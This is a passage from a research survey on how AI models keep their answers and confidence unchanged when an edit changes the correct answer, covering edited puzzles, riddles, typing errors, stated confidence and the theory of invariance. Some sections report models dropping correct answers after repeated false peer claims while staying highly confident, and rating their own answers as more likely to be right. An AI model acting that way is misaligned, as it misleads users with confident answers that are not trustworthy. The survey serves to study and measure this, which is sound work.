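In one of these problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The original problem is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups of three are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the edited problem, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are now 720 ways to choose the three in order. Any of the ten people can be second, and the two neighbours can present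 in either order, so the answer is 20/720, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the edited problem in half of 20 attempts. It sometimes reduced the new condition to "all three sit consecutively" and answered 1/12, and about 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

Such exact repeats of the old answer made up less than 10% of the errors on hard edits for 15 of the 18 models. More often, a model reached a new wrong answer by using an unsuitable method or making an ordinary mistake. These errors matter just as much to a user, but they are not excessive invariance in the strict sense, because the output changed.

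The models also didn't depend much on having seen a particular problem in MATH's official training set. o1-mini's accuracy fell by 14.6 points on hard edits of problems from that set and by 17.4 points on hard edits of problems from the test set. The comparison is imperfect because the test problems are also public, so models may have trained on them too.

Placing an old solution in the prompt gives stronger evidence that it can mislead a model. When Huang and colleagues showed models the original problem and its solution before giving them the hard edit, the models solved some problems they had previously failed and failed others they had previously solved. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and most models gained less than five percentage points. The study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models were less confident when they applied the wrong method.

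### Puzzles that are no longer tricky

Difficulty is a less likely explanation when the edited problem is easy. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 simple text problems in Chinese, many from children's puzzle collections, and changed a key condition in each. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the edited version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

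OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1% on the original problems and 29.9% on the edited ones, the highest score on the edited set with an ordinary prompt. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. Reasoning at length before answering didn't help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 25.1% on the edited problems with it and 26.8% without it.

The researchers chose original problems that leading models could solve, which makes the drop larger than it would be for a random selection. A model may also assume that every puzzle has a solution, and 32 of the 158 edited problems, including the one with the cars, have none in the usual sense. A model that failed only those 32 would still score about 80%.

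A model might also treat the edit as a typing error and answer the question the user probably meant. To test this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. This instruction raised o1's score on the edited problems from 29.9% to 41.0%, so assuming a typing error may explain some of its mistakes. But across all models, the average drop from the original to the edited problems shrank only from 52.0 to 46.9 points. The instruction also made some models too strict about the original problems. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on them fell from 81.9% to 44.4%.

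*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) tested more recent models and compared them with people, using 30 well-known riddles edited to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version, he leaves on Monday, and the explanation is simply that Monday comes three days after Friday.

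Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the edited ones. The 100 human participants found the edited riddles easier, scoring 80.5% on them and 50.5% on the real ones, so ordinary difficulty is an unlikely explanation for the models' errors on the edited riddles. In 90.8% of those errors, the model had looked for a trick that wasn't there.

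Fascendini and colleagues also tested recall directly by giving each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the edited version (0.76). This is a correlation, but general difficulty would not easily explain why it is positive for the original riddles and negative for the edited ones.

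Models also make this kind of error on questions that weren't edited from a famous one. For example, people usually walk to a nearby place, but someone going to a nearby car wash to wash their car has to drive. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that models averaged 40% accuracy on questions with an unstated physical constraint like this, and attributes the errors to a familiar pattern overriding the models' knowledge of cars. The questions weren't paired with versions that lack the constraint, so the result doesn't show how much the constraint itself lowered accuracy.

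### How much newer models have improved

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the newer models, did much better than average on the edited riddles. It was right on 91% of all the riddles, and since half of them were edited, it must have solved at least about 82% of those. But improvement was uneven, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops in accuracy from the real riddles to the edited ones. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in more than a third of the edited riddles.

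In 2025, o1 had the highest score on the edited puzzles of Yan and colleagues, at 29.9%, or 41.0% when told to read them literally. Both scores are far below Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but the two studies used different questions and different rules for choosing them, so the comparison can't show how fast models have improved.

The riddle study probably also underestimates the newer models, because it switched off their extended reasoning and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, the models that did not reason step by step did worst on disguised versions of famous probability puzzles. Those versions were meant to keep the original structure, so they mainly tested whether models could solve a puzzle without its familiar wording. Some stronger models recognised the original anyway. The Monty Hall variant with the reversed answer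 did test whether models noticed a changed condition, and several missed it.

Newer models therefore make fewer of these errors, but they still make some. These puzzle results measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether a model that looks for a trick that isn't there is 95% or 55% confident in its wrong answer. The user gets a warning only if that confidence is low.

### Confidence before and after a change

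*HLE-Verified* (2026) repaired many of the questions that contained mistakes in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, and compared each model's confidence before and after. For questions with a mistake in the wording, average confidence was about 1.8 to 11.1 percentage points higher after the repair, depending on the model.

Confidence therefore changed in a sensible direction after the edits. But these aren't the matched pairs needed here, because a flawed question may have no right answer, and the comparison doesn't isolate cases where a model repeated an answer that the edit had made wrong. The changes are also modest: a fall of 11 points would take an answer from 95% confidence to 84%, still high enough for many users to accept it.

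*Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models that process both images and text by keeping the question the same and having a user dispute the answer. Some models abandoned a correct answer after the user made the same false claim three times. The models' answers changed often, but no model's average stated confidence moved by more than 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. This failure is oversensitivity rather than excessive invariance, but the user again got little warning. However, an average can hide larger changes in opposite directions, and two of the models gave usable confidence values too rarely for a reliable comparison.

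### Corrupted prompts and diffusion models

The most detailed recent measurements of confidence on two versions of a prompt come from a study of typing errors. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, August 2026) compares two types of language model. An autoregressive model, such as LLaMA-3-8B, writes one token after another. A diffusion language model, such as LLaDA-8B, starts with every token of its answer hidden and reveals them over several steps, beginning with those it is most confident about.

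The confidence score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. For diffusion models, each probability comes from the step that revealed the token. Three tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.5 give a score of 0.78, slightly below their ordinary average of 0.80.

The researchers gave the models 400 school mathematics problems, then the same problems with some neighbouring characters swapped. LLaDA's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. In a separate analysis of the corrupted problems, LLaDA's average confidence was 0.983 on wrong answers and 0.986 on right ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. LLaMA's averages were 0.887 on wrong answers and 0.901 on right ones.

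LLaMA's confidence was therefore lower on its errors, but only by 0.014. The models differed more in how high their scores were. On the corrupted problems, LLaDA's confidence was above 0.95 on 99.2% of its errors, compared with 2.2% for LLaMA. Accepting only answers above 0.95 would exclude nearly all of LLaMA's errors, but probably also most of its right answers, which averaged 0.901.

Yadav and colleagues show that this difference is largely one of scale. Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that makes probabilities less extreme, cut the share of LLaDA's errors above 0.95 from 99.2% to 0.4%. It didn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stayed at 0.575. The AUROCs are a fairer comparison:

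| Model | Type | Clean problems | Corrupted problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 0.666 | 0.575 |
| DREAM-7B | Diffusion | 0.565 | 0.540 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Autoregressive | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Autoregressive | 0.624 | 0.612 |

Both autoregressive models ranked their answers better than the diffusion models on corrupted problems. But LLaMA's AUROC fell by 0.113 and LLaDA's by 0.091, so the diffusion models did not clearly lose more of their ability to rank answers. LLaMA's lead over LLaDA on the corrupted problems was also not statistically significant. With only two models of each type, the results don't support a conclusion about diffusion models in general.

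A typing error differs from an answer-changing edit because it normally leaves the right answer unchanged, so LLaDA's new errors are closer to oversensitivity. There may be exceptions. If a swap turns 48 into 84, the model can correctly solve the problem it received and still be marked wrong, because the researchers compared its answer with the answer to the original problem. The experiment shows that confidence can stay almost the same while accuracy falls by a third, but not how LLaDA's confidence would change if someone deliberately changed a condition.

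Typing errors can do less damage than this. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, removed accents and apostrophes or added keyboard errors to French multiple-choice questions, changing up to about 10% of the words. Six autoregressive models lost only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points of accuracy. Their Brier scores got slightly worse, but their calibration error didn't consistently rise or fall as the number of typing errors increased. Within each model family, the larger models lost less accuracy, but the quality of their probabilities didn't consistently decline less.

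## Stated confidence when the answer is swapped

Researchers can also keep the question the same and ask a model how likely a different answer is to be right. This is the reverse of a matched pair, which keeps the old answer and changes the question. For example, a lens that is thicker at the edges than in the middle is concave, so a model asked about such a lens should give "concave" more confidence than "convex". If it gives both answers the same number, a user can't tell from its confidence which one is right.

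Tests that swap the answer are easier to build than tests that edit the question, because any wrong answer will do. They also keep the question the same, whereas editing a question can make it harder.

### Stability and sensitivity

Rewording an answer shouldn't change a model's confidence in it, but changing its meaning usually should. Xia and colleagues turned these two requirements into measures. They sampled ten answers to each question, and GPT-4o sorted the answers into groups with the same meaning. Stability measures how little confidence varies within the largest group:

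stability = 1 − (average standard deviation of confidence within the largest group).

Sensitivity compares the largest group with the smallest. If D(A, B) is the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer in group A and an answer in group B, then

sensitivity = average of |D(largest, smallest) − D(largest, largest)|.

Both averages include all questions. The simulated score mentioned earlier, which depended on a question's difficulty but not on the answer, has a perfect stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

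Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence scores on 11 models, although only five of the scores were available for GPT-4o. The table shows the range of averages across four sets of factual questions.

| Confidence score | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.92–0.94 | 0.16–0.20 |
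| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.89–0.95 | 0.10–0.23 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last probe's output can't depend on the answer, because the probe uses activations from before the answer exists. Models state their confidence after answering, but stated confidence was almost as insensitive to the answer. GPT-4o's sensitivity was 0.109 for stated confidence, somewhat above average, and 0.226 for the probability of "True", about the average for all models.

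Low sensitivity isn't always a fault, because two answers with different meanings can both be wrong, and the formula gives zero when all ten answers mean the same. Xia and colleagues therefore also separated cases where only one answer was right from cases where both were right or both wrong. For the probability of "True", sensitivity was 0.347 in the first group and 0.231 in the second. For stated confidence, it was 0.089 and 0.084, so sensitivity barely depended on whether the change of meaning had made the answer wrong.

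High sensitivity isn't always good either, because the measure ignores which answer gets the higher confidence. On the lens question, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters stated 100% confidence in "convex" and 0% in "concave". Its sensitivity was therefore 1, the maximum, even though the correct answer was "concave".

### Right answers and plausible wrong ones

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured whether models state higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. They gave five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a question, inserted an answer where the model's own guess would normally go, and had the model write only the probability. The answer was either right or a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. If no such wrong answer existed, they used the right answer to another, randomly chosen question to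 check that confidence could fall at all.

| Answer | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Model's own, right | 0.913 |
| Model's own, wrong | 0.813 |
| Supplied, right | 0.821 |
| Supplied, plausible but wrong | 0.761 |
| Supplied, from another question | 0.183 |

These averages come from different sets of questions, so the gaps between them can mislead. When Kim and Kang compared answers to the same question, the right answer got only 0.056 more confidence on average than the plausible wrong one. The right answer got more confidence in 32% of pairs, the wrong answer got more in 22%, and the two tied in 46%, so the AUROC within a question is only 0.55.

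The models' stated confidence did drop when the answer obviously didn't belong to the question. This would be consistent with *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which treats stated confidence as an evaluation of how well the question and answer fit together. On that account, confidence could stay high for a plausible wrong answer because it also fits the question fairly well.

The difference is small partly because plausible wrong answers mostly exist for hard questions. The models' own accuracy on these questions was only 23.6%, so they often had little basis for preferring the right answer. But a model without that basis should give both answers low confidence, and these models gave the plausible wrong answers an average confidence of 0.761.

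Stated confidence depended more on the wording of a right answer than on whether the answer was right. One of the datasets, TriviaQA, lists several accepted forms of each answer. Confidence was 0.114 higher for the main form than for the first alternative, about twice the difference between right and plausible wrong answers. When Kim and Kang supplied the alternative form as the right answer, confidence was 0.019 lower than for the plausible wrong answer.

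Familiarity may explain this, since the main form matched the models' own right answers in 77% of cases and the alternative matched them in only 18%. It may also explain why stability looked good in the tests by Xia and colleagues. Their models wrote all the rewordings themselves, so even the less common ones were probably fairly familiar.

Stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that kept each answer fixed and used several equivalent prompts to ask how likely it was to be true. The probability changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4.0 to 9.1% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8 because of the prompt alone. These changes are about as large as the 0.056 difference between right answers and plausible wrong ones in Kim and Kang's results, though the models were different.

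### Answers presented as the model's own

Kim and Kang also found that when a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own answer slightly more confidence than it gave another model's wrong answer (by 0.044) or the right answer (by 0.008). The prompt didn't say who had written each answer, so the model may simply have favoured the one it already found most likely. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar result for a small Qwen model, whose stated confidence depended on which answer it had committed to and largely not on whether that answer was right.

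Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed six open models multiple-choice questions, each with one of its four options given as the answer. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, and the model then rated its confidence in it. They repeated this for all four options, so the model was often rating an answer it would not have chosen.

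Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The average increase was 15.8 percentage points for the probability of "True", 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The increase ranged from 1.5 points for one model and method to 46.1 for another. For GPT-5.2, the increases on the same three measures were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points, respectively. The open models also showed the effect on school mathematics and on questions without listed options.

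This differs from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, which would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly treats having produced an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. That would be reasonable if models produced only answers they had good grounds for, but the researchers had chosen these answers.

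Since exactly one option is right, a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. The models were overconfident in both cases, but more so when the answers were presented as their own.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, and doing so improved calibration. But lowering every score improves the calibration of any overconfident model, even if its ranking of answers stays the same. The two highest totals, 315% and 243%, average about 79% and 61% per option. Giving every option 61% instead of 79% would improve a model's Brier score from 0.48 to 0.32, although its confidence still wouldn't distinguish right answers from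 wrong ones.

In general, the researchers saw no clear difference between the model's confidence in right and wrong options, whether an option was presented as the user's answer or the model's own. But some wrong options got close to 0% confidence as the user's answer and up to 60% as the model's own, so for these options changing the supposed author did reveal an error.

### Confidence after a model changes its answer

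In *Geometric Parrots*, models gave up right answers during a conversation after repeated false claims, but their average stated confidence hardly changed. Each model first answered a question about an image and stated its confidence. It then received a message in which three supposed peers all contradicted its answer, giving the same alternative and the same justification. A control message contained only a request for a final answer.

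The false claims made every model abandon right answers more often than the control message did. The increase was 9.9 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 16.2 for Claude Opus 5 and 61.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's average confidence meanwhile rose from 0.917 to 0.951. The control is important because some models change their answers without pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, dropped 12.8% of its right answers when asked only for a final answer.

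The average confidence also covers questions that the model first got wrong. On these, the peers gave the right answer, and models adopted it 72 to 95 percentage points more often than they corrected themselves after the control message. In the average, justified increases in confidence on corrected answers could therefore hide justified decreases on right answers that the model abandoned. But in one published example, a model that abandoned a right answer and a model that kept it both stated a confidence of 0.99 before and after. The model that changed its answer justified the new one by describing three holes that weren't in the image.

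Unchanged confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones worse than chance in this situation. Suppose a model always adopts the peers' answer, so that every right answer becomes wrong and every wrong answer becomes right. If its confidence on each question stays the same, an AUROC of 0.8 before the message becomes 0.2 after it, and the wrong answers tend to have the higher scores.

Stated confidence can rise after a model receives a wrong answer. In exploratory results from *The Civilization Framework* (2026), where models had limited means of checking claims, confidence rose by 29.2 percentage points when the model changed its answer and by 10.6 when it didn't. Some of the replaced answers were already wrong, so not every change made the model less accurate.

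The probability of "True" responded much better in *Not One Belief*. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. A user then disputed every answer and supplied a wrong alternative, which led the model to abandon 30 of its right answers. On those 30, the probability of "True" fell by 0.845 on average, so the model scored its new answers very low even as it adopted them. The probability fell by only 0.171 on answers that were wrong both before and after. When the user supplied the right answer instead, it rose by 0.148 on the answers this corrected.

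In the same conversations, average stated confidence fell whatever the user wrote. It dropped by 0.17 when the user gave a wrong answer and by 0.15 when the user gave a right one, even though the right answers raised accuracy from 59.5% to 84.5%. It also fell by 0.10 when the user just agreed, so the decline seems to come mostly from the extra turn and not from the evidence. The change varied by model, and Phi-4's stated confidence rose in all four main conditions.

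### Where confidence does better

In the same experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of "True" had an AUROC of 0.862 after the user supplied wrong answers, about the same as before. It still usually ranked right answers above wrong ones, while token likelihood became much less reliable. This result comes from one fairly small model, but it agrees with the higher sensitivity that Xia and colleagues measured for this score.

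Stated confidence can also help compare answers to different questions. In Kim and Kang's tests, its average AUROC for the models' own answers was 0.702. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports that self-reported confidence from a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model ranked answers better than agreement among three further samples did. Agreement had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790.

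*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.751 for a Gemini model's stated confidence on medical exam questions. Across the study's six combinations of model and question set, stated confidence tended to be better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones where accuracy was higher. Six cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but if there is one, the leading models may do better on swapped answers than the small models Kim and Kang tested.

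All these AUROCs compare answers to different questions, so they may partly reflect how difficult the questions were, as explained earlier.

### From swapped answers to edited questions

The earlier school uniform example shows how the two kinds of test are related. The argument is that uniforms worsen social divisions, and the table gives the right answer for each version of the debate question.

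| Question | "Against" | "For" |
|---|---|---|
| Should uniforms be worn? | Right | Wrong |
| Should uniforms be banned? | Wrong | Right |

An answer swap compares a model's confidence in two answers to the same question, so it doesn't show whether confidence in one answer changes when the question is edited. Suppose a model gives "against" 90% and "for" 10% regardless of the question. If "against" is the correct answer to the original question, the model does perfectly on the swap. If an edit then makes "for" correct, the model still gives "against" 90%, which is now a confident error.

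The same problem affects any score that simply adds a part for the question to a part for the answer. Write c(q, a) for the confidence in answer a to question q, and suppose that c(q, a) = g(q) + h(a). Then

c(worn, against) + c(banned, for) = c(worn, for) + c(banned, against).

The left side is the total confidence in the two right combinations, and the right side is the total for the two wrong ones. Because the totals are equal, such a score can't give the right combinations more confidence on average. A score can do that only if it depends on how the question and answer go together. A full test would therefore measure confidence in all four combinations, but none of these studies did.

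A model that does well when answers are swapped may therefore still do badly when questions are edited. A bad result on swapped answers is more informative, because an old answer to an edited question often resembles the answers that kept high confidence in the swap tests. It is usually plausible, and the model produced it. The security-patch tests were closer to the edited-question case, since they kept the answer "yes" and changed the code. In those tests, the probability of "yes" was near chance for most models.

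Even so, the swap results can't be used to predict how far confidence would fall after an edit. Kim and Kang's models often lacked the fact they needed, whereas an edited puzzle usually contains everything required to solve it. Rating its old answer might lead a model to detect the changed condition it missed when answering.

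## Why the confidence does not move

The failures described so far come from very different models. In most of these failures, the model's confidence did change after the edit, but it either fell too little to warn anyone or rose.

| Case | What changed | How researchers knew the truth | Did the answer change? | Did the confidence change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 on A31P | One residue | Crystal structures | No | Mean pLDDT fell from 97.8 to 93.7 |
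| Four co-folding models on CDK2 with ATP | 11 residues in the pocket | Simulations | Mostly no | Still considerable, according to Masters and colleagues |
| Open models on vulnerable functions | A security patch | Records of the vulnerability | No in 72–97% of pairs | Almost always, but in the right direction in only 34–58% of pairs |
| BERT on edited questions | A name in the question | People checked a sample of edits | No, because the search required the old answer | Rose from 72.9% to 78.2% on average where the search succeeded |
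| Models rating a supplied answer | A wrong answer replaced the right one | Accepted answers in the datasets | Researchers chose the answer | Fell by 0.056 on average |
| LLaDA on school mathematics | Typing errors | Answers to the original problems | Often, since accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3% | Fell from 0.988 to 0.982 |
| Models writing short functions | Nothing; passing and failing programs compared | Tests | Not applicable | 0.007–0.012 lower for failing programs on HumanEval+ |

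The first four rows are the best evidence about answer-changing edits. An explanation for them has to account for confidence that responds weakly or wrongly, as well as confidence that does not change. It also has to account for the successes, such as GPT-4 rejecting nearly all programs with injected bugs.

### When the edit barely changes the representation

A network turns its input x into a list of numbers, its internal representation φ(x). Suppose it calculates both its answer and its confidence c(x) from this list. Suppose also that the confidence never changes by more than L times the distance between two representations. Then, for an edited input x′,

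|c(x) − c(x′)| ≤ L‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

If the Lipschitz constant L is 2 and the two representations are 0.01 apart, the confidence can change by at most 0.02. The same kind of bound applies to the scores that decide the answer, so the answer also stays the same unless two answers were almost tied. This would explain why the model so often keeps both its answer and its confidence when the correct answer changes.

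The bound works in only one direction, because a large change in φ(x) can leave the confidence unchanged. A common formula for the confidence is c = σ(w · φ(x) + b), where w and b are learned and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Editing x to x′ changes the input to σ by w · (φ(x′) − φ(x)), which is zero if the change in φ is at right angles to w, however large that change is.

The squeezing also makes high confidence hard to lower. Reducing the number inside the brackets by 1 can lower a confidence of 0.62 to 0.38, but it lowers 0.98 only to 0.95. A model that starts out very confident therefore needs a much larger internal change before its confidence drops noticeably.

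*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes an extreme case called feature collapse, in which a network places its representations of unfamiliar inputs among those of familiar ones. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks* (2024) points out that the unfamiliar inputs are impossible to detect, even in principle, if the two kinds overlap completely. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. In *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), two small networks had the same accuracy on a toy dataset, even though one gave the two classes strongly correlated representations.

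Collapse may be a side effect of successful training. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates it to neural collapse, the tendency of trained classifiers to give all inputs of one class nearly the same representation. This similarity makes it easy to pick a class, but it removes differences between inputs that a confidence score might depend on.

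Distance-aware networks are meant to prevent this. They keep distances between representations in proportion to distances between inputs:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖.

The lower limit keeps different inputs from collapsing into the same representation, and the upper limit keeps small input changes from having large effects. Many of these networks use spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights according to how much they can stretch a vector. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) warns that a small upper limit also squeezes representations together, which makes collapse worse.

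For a small edit, the lower limit guarantees only a small change in the representation. If L₁ is 0.5 and the edit has a size of 0.01, the representation must change by at least 0.005. Distance-aware networks are better suited to inputs far from the training data than to edited questions, which are usually close to familiar ones.

A better distance would put "worn" and "banned" far apart and two wordings of the same question close together. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that choosing a suitable distance is hard for complex data. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as solving the task itself. With a perfect distance, inputs with the same right answer would always be closer together than inputs with different ones, so anyone could answer a new question by copying the answer of its nearest labelled neighbour.

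Lost information may partly explain the protein results. Masters and colleagues think the alignment and the template structures very likely stay identical after their edits, because a database search still finds the same relatives. But the network also receives the mutated sequence. Boltz-1 and Chai-1 stacked ATP against a newly added tryptophan, so information about at least some of the new residues reached the part of the network that places the atoms. BERT's probability and the open models' probability of "yes" also changed after the edits. A complete loss of information about the edits therefore can't explain these cases, although a partial loss might contribute.

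### Image classifiers that ignore what they know

A network can also keep the information without using it. Jacobsen and colleagues showed this in 2018 with an image classifier whose layers are all reversible, so its final numbers determine the image exactly. One group of these numbers, z_s, contains one score per class and determines both the label and its probability. The other numbers, z_n, affect neither. On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, the classifier had an error rate of 29.5%, similar to the 30.4% of ResNet-18, a widely used network.

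The researchers took z_s from one image and z_n from another, then ran the network F backwards to produce a new image:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n).

The new image looked like the one that supplied z_n, but the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the image that supplied z_s, so the label and confidence did not change. A similar attack on an ordinary network, ResNet-152, also succeeded, though the scores matched only approximately.

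A second classifier, trained only on the numbers the original classifier ignored (z_n), recognized handwritten digits more accurately than the original did, so the information about the digit was still in the network.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which penalises a model for giving the right label a low probability. Write y for the label and I(y; x) for the amount of information the image carries about it. Because the network is reversible,

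I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s),

where the last term is what z_n would add for someone who already knows z_s. Training increases only I(y; z_s). Once z_s predicts the training labels well, the network gains almost nothing by moving further information out of z_n.

They tested this by adding a single pixel to each training image, in a position that identified the digit. A ResNet made no errors on these images, but its error rate was 73.8% on test images without the pixel. This shows that the network had learned to rely on the pixel and largely neglect the shape of the digit. It isn't excessive invariance in the strict sense, because removing the pixel doesn't change the right answer.

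A modified loss that penalises information about the label in z_n reduced the reversible network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7%. The mathematical guarantee for this loss requires that the edit not make z_n more informative than it was in training, and that z_s and z_n not reveal more together than they do separately. Real edits may not meet either condition.

### How robustness can make invariance worse

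The edits in that study replaced most of an image, but a classifier can also be excessively invariant to small edits. A common defence against oversensitivity can cause this by training the classifier to give the same label to every image within a distance ε of a training image.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give the extreme example of a classifier that always gives the same answer. It is perfectly robust to small changes, but it also ignores every change that matters. Their more realistic example is a classifier that first turns each pixel fully black or fully white, which removes most small disturbances. But an image that people see as a 1 and another that they see as a 4 can become identical after this step, and no later part of the network can tell them apart.

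Tramèr and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Let ε* be the size of the smallest edit that changes the right label, and suppose some larger edit leaves the right label unchanged. A classifier robust only to edits smaller than ε* may get the larger edit wrong, but one robust enough to handle the larger edit must get the smaller, label-changing edit wrong.

This argument assumes that the distance used in training doesn't match the true labels. Simple distances between pixels clearly don't match them for natural images. The protein Rop is another example, if distance is the number of replaced residues. Its variant APA has three replacements and keeps the native shape, while A31P has one and changes it. A program that kept its prediction for every protein within three replacements of Rop would be right about APA and wrong about A31P.

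The trade-off can be avoided for some networks and distances. According to the 2019 paper, when a classifier only multiplies its input by a matrix, its oversensitivity depends on how much the matrix can stretch an input, and its excessive invariance depends on how much the matrix can shrink one. These two properties can vary independently.

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether small edits change the right label by editing images of handwritten digits to look more like the nearest training image of a different digit. Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unedited. The researchers counted an edit as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. They then compared the human labels with those from an ordinary classifier and five robust ones, using only images whose human label had changed.

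| Edit | Successful edits | Ordinary classifier agreed with people | Robust classifiers agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 pixels, each by any amount | 55% | 80% | 27–58% |
| Any pixels, each by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0–19% |
| Any pixels, each by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8–27% |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The robust classifiers did worse than the ordinary one on every kind of edit, although some of their defences were not designed for edits this large or of this type. The second row also comes from a small number of images. Tramèr and colleagues also trained classifiers to withstand larger and larger changes, and found that the more robust classifiers agreed with people less.

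One classifier, tested separately, came with a mathematical proof that it would keep the correct original label for 87% of the standard test images after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof was valid, but the original label was often no longer right after an image was edited. On the 100 automatically edited images, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 images edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

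These results cover the models' labels, not their confidence. They also don't directly explain the failures of AlphaFold, BERT or the code models, which this kind of robustness training did not cause. The ordinary classifier's 80% on the first kind of edit shows that a model trained only for accuracy can be fairly sensitive to small changes that matter.

### Training data with few matched pairs

Tramèr and colleagues explain that an excessively invariant classifier can fit its training data only if no two training images closer than ε have different labels. Handwritten digits seem to meet this condition because the people who prepared the images centred and straightened them. As a result, features that are unreliable in general can work well on these images. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this collection, and it remains one after changes of 0.4 per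 pixel.

The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues includes an artificial task in which a classifier has to tell whether a point in a 500-dimensional space is at a distance of 1 or 1.3 from the centre. The classifier ignores ten of the 500 coordinates. Those ten contribute only about 2% of a random point's squared distance on average, so the classifier is right on nearly every test point. But if a point at a distance of 1 is moved along the ignored coordinates until its distance is 1.3, the right answer changes while the classifier's output stays exactly the same.

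Training also provides only a weak signal for correcting the confidence when a failure is rare. Suppose an edit makes a model wrong at a confidence of 0.9 on one training example in 1,000. Learning to report 0 on those examples would lower the mean squared error of its confidence by 0.81/1,000, or about 0.0008. A model that reports 0.9 and is right nine times out of ten has an error of 0.09, so the improvement would be less than 1%. A confidence score based on how familiar the input looks would therefore do almost as well as one that also caught these failures.

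Some results on generated code fit this account. Rathnasuriya and Yang calculated six confidence scores from the prompt, before the model wrote any code. Such scores can reflect how hard or familiar a task looks, but not whether the program contains a bug. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, the best of these scores had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the best score that used the finished program. For the other three models on those tasks, the scores that used the program did better, though none exceeded 0.70.

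Rathnasuriya and Yang also point to how models are trained and tested. Models learn to predict the next token, not whether the finished program works. Standard code benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, so a model that flags its own failures scores no higher than one that doesn't.

In drug binding, training data are scarce for many combinations of pocket and ligand, which may be why co-folding models do worse on unfamiliar complexes. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that when a model was wrong, it had either never generated the correct pose or generated it but not ranked it first. It also suggests that data held by the pharmaceutical industry could help, including records of molecules that don't bind. Those records would supply some of the negative examples that structure databases lack.

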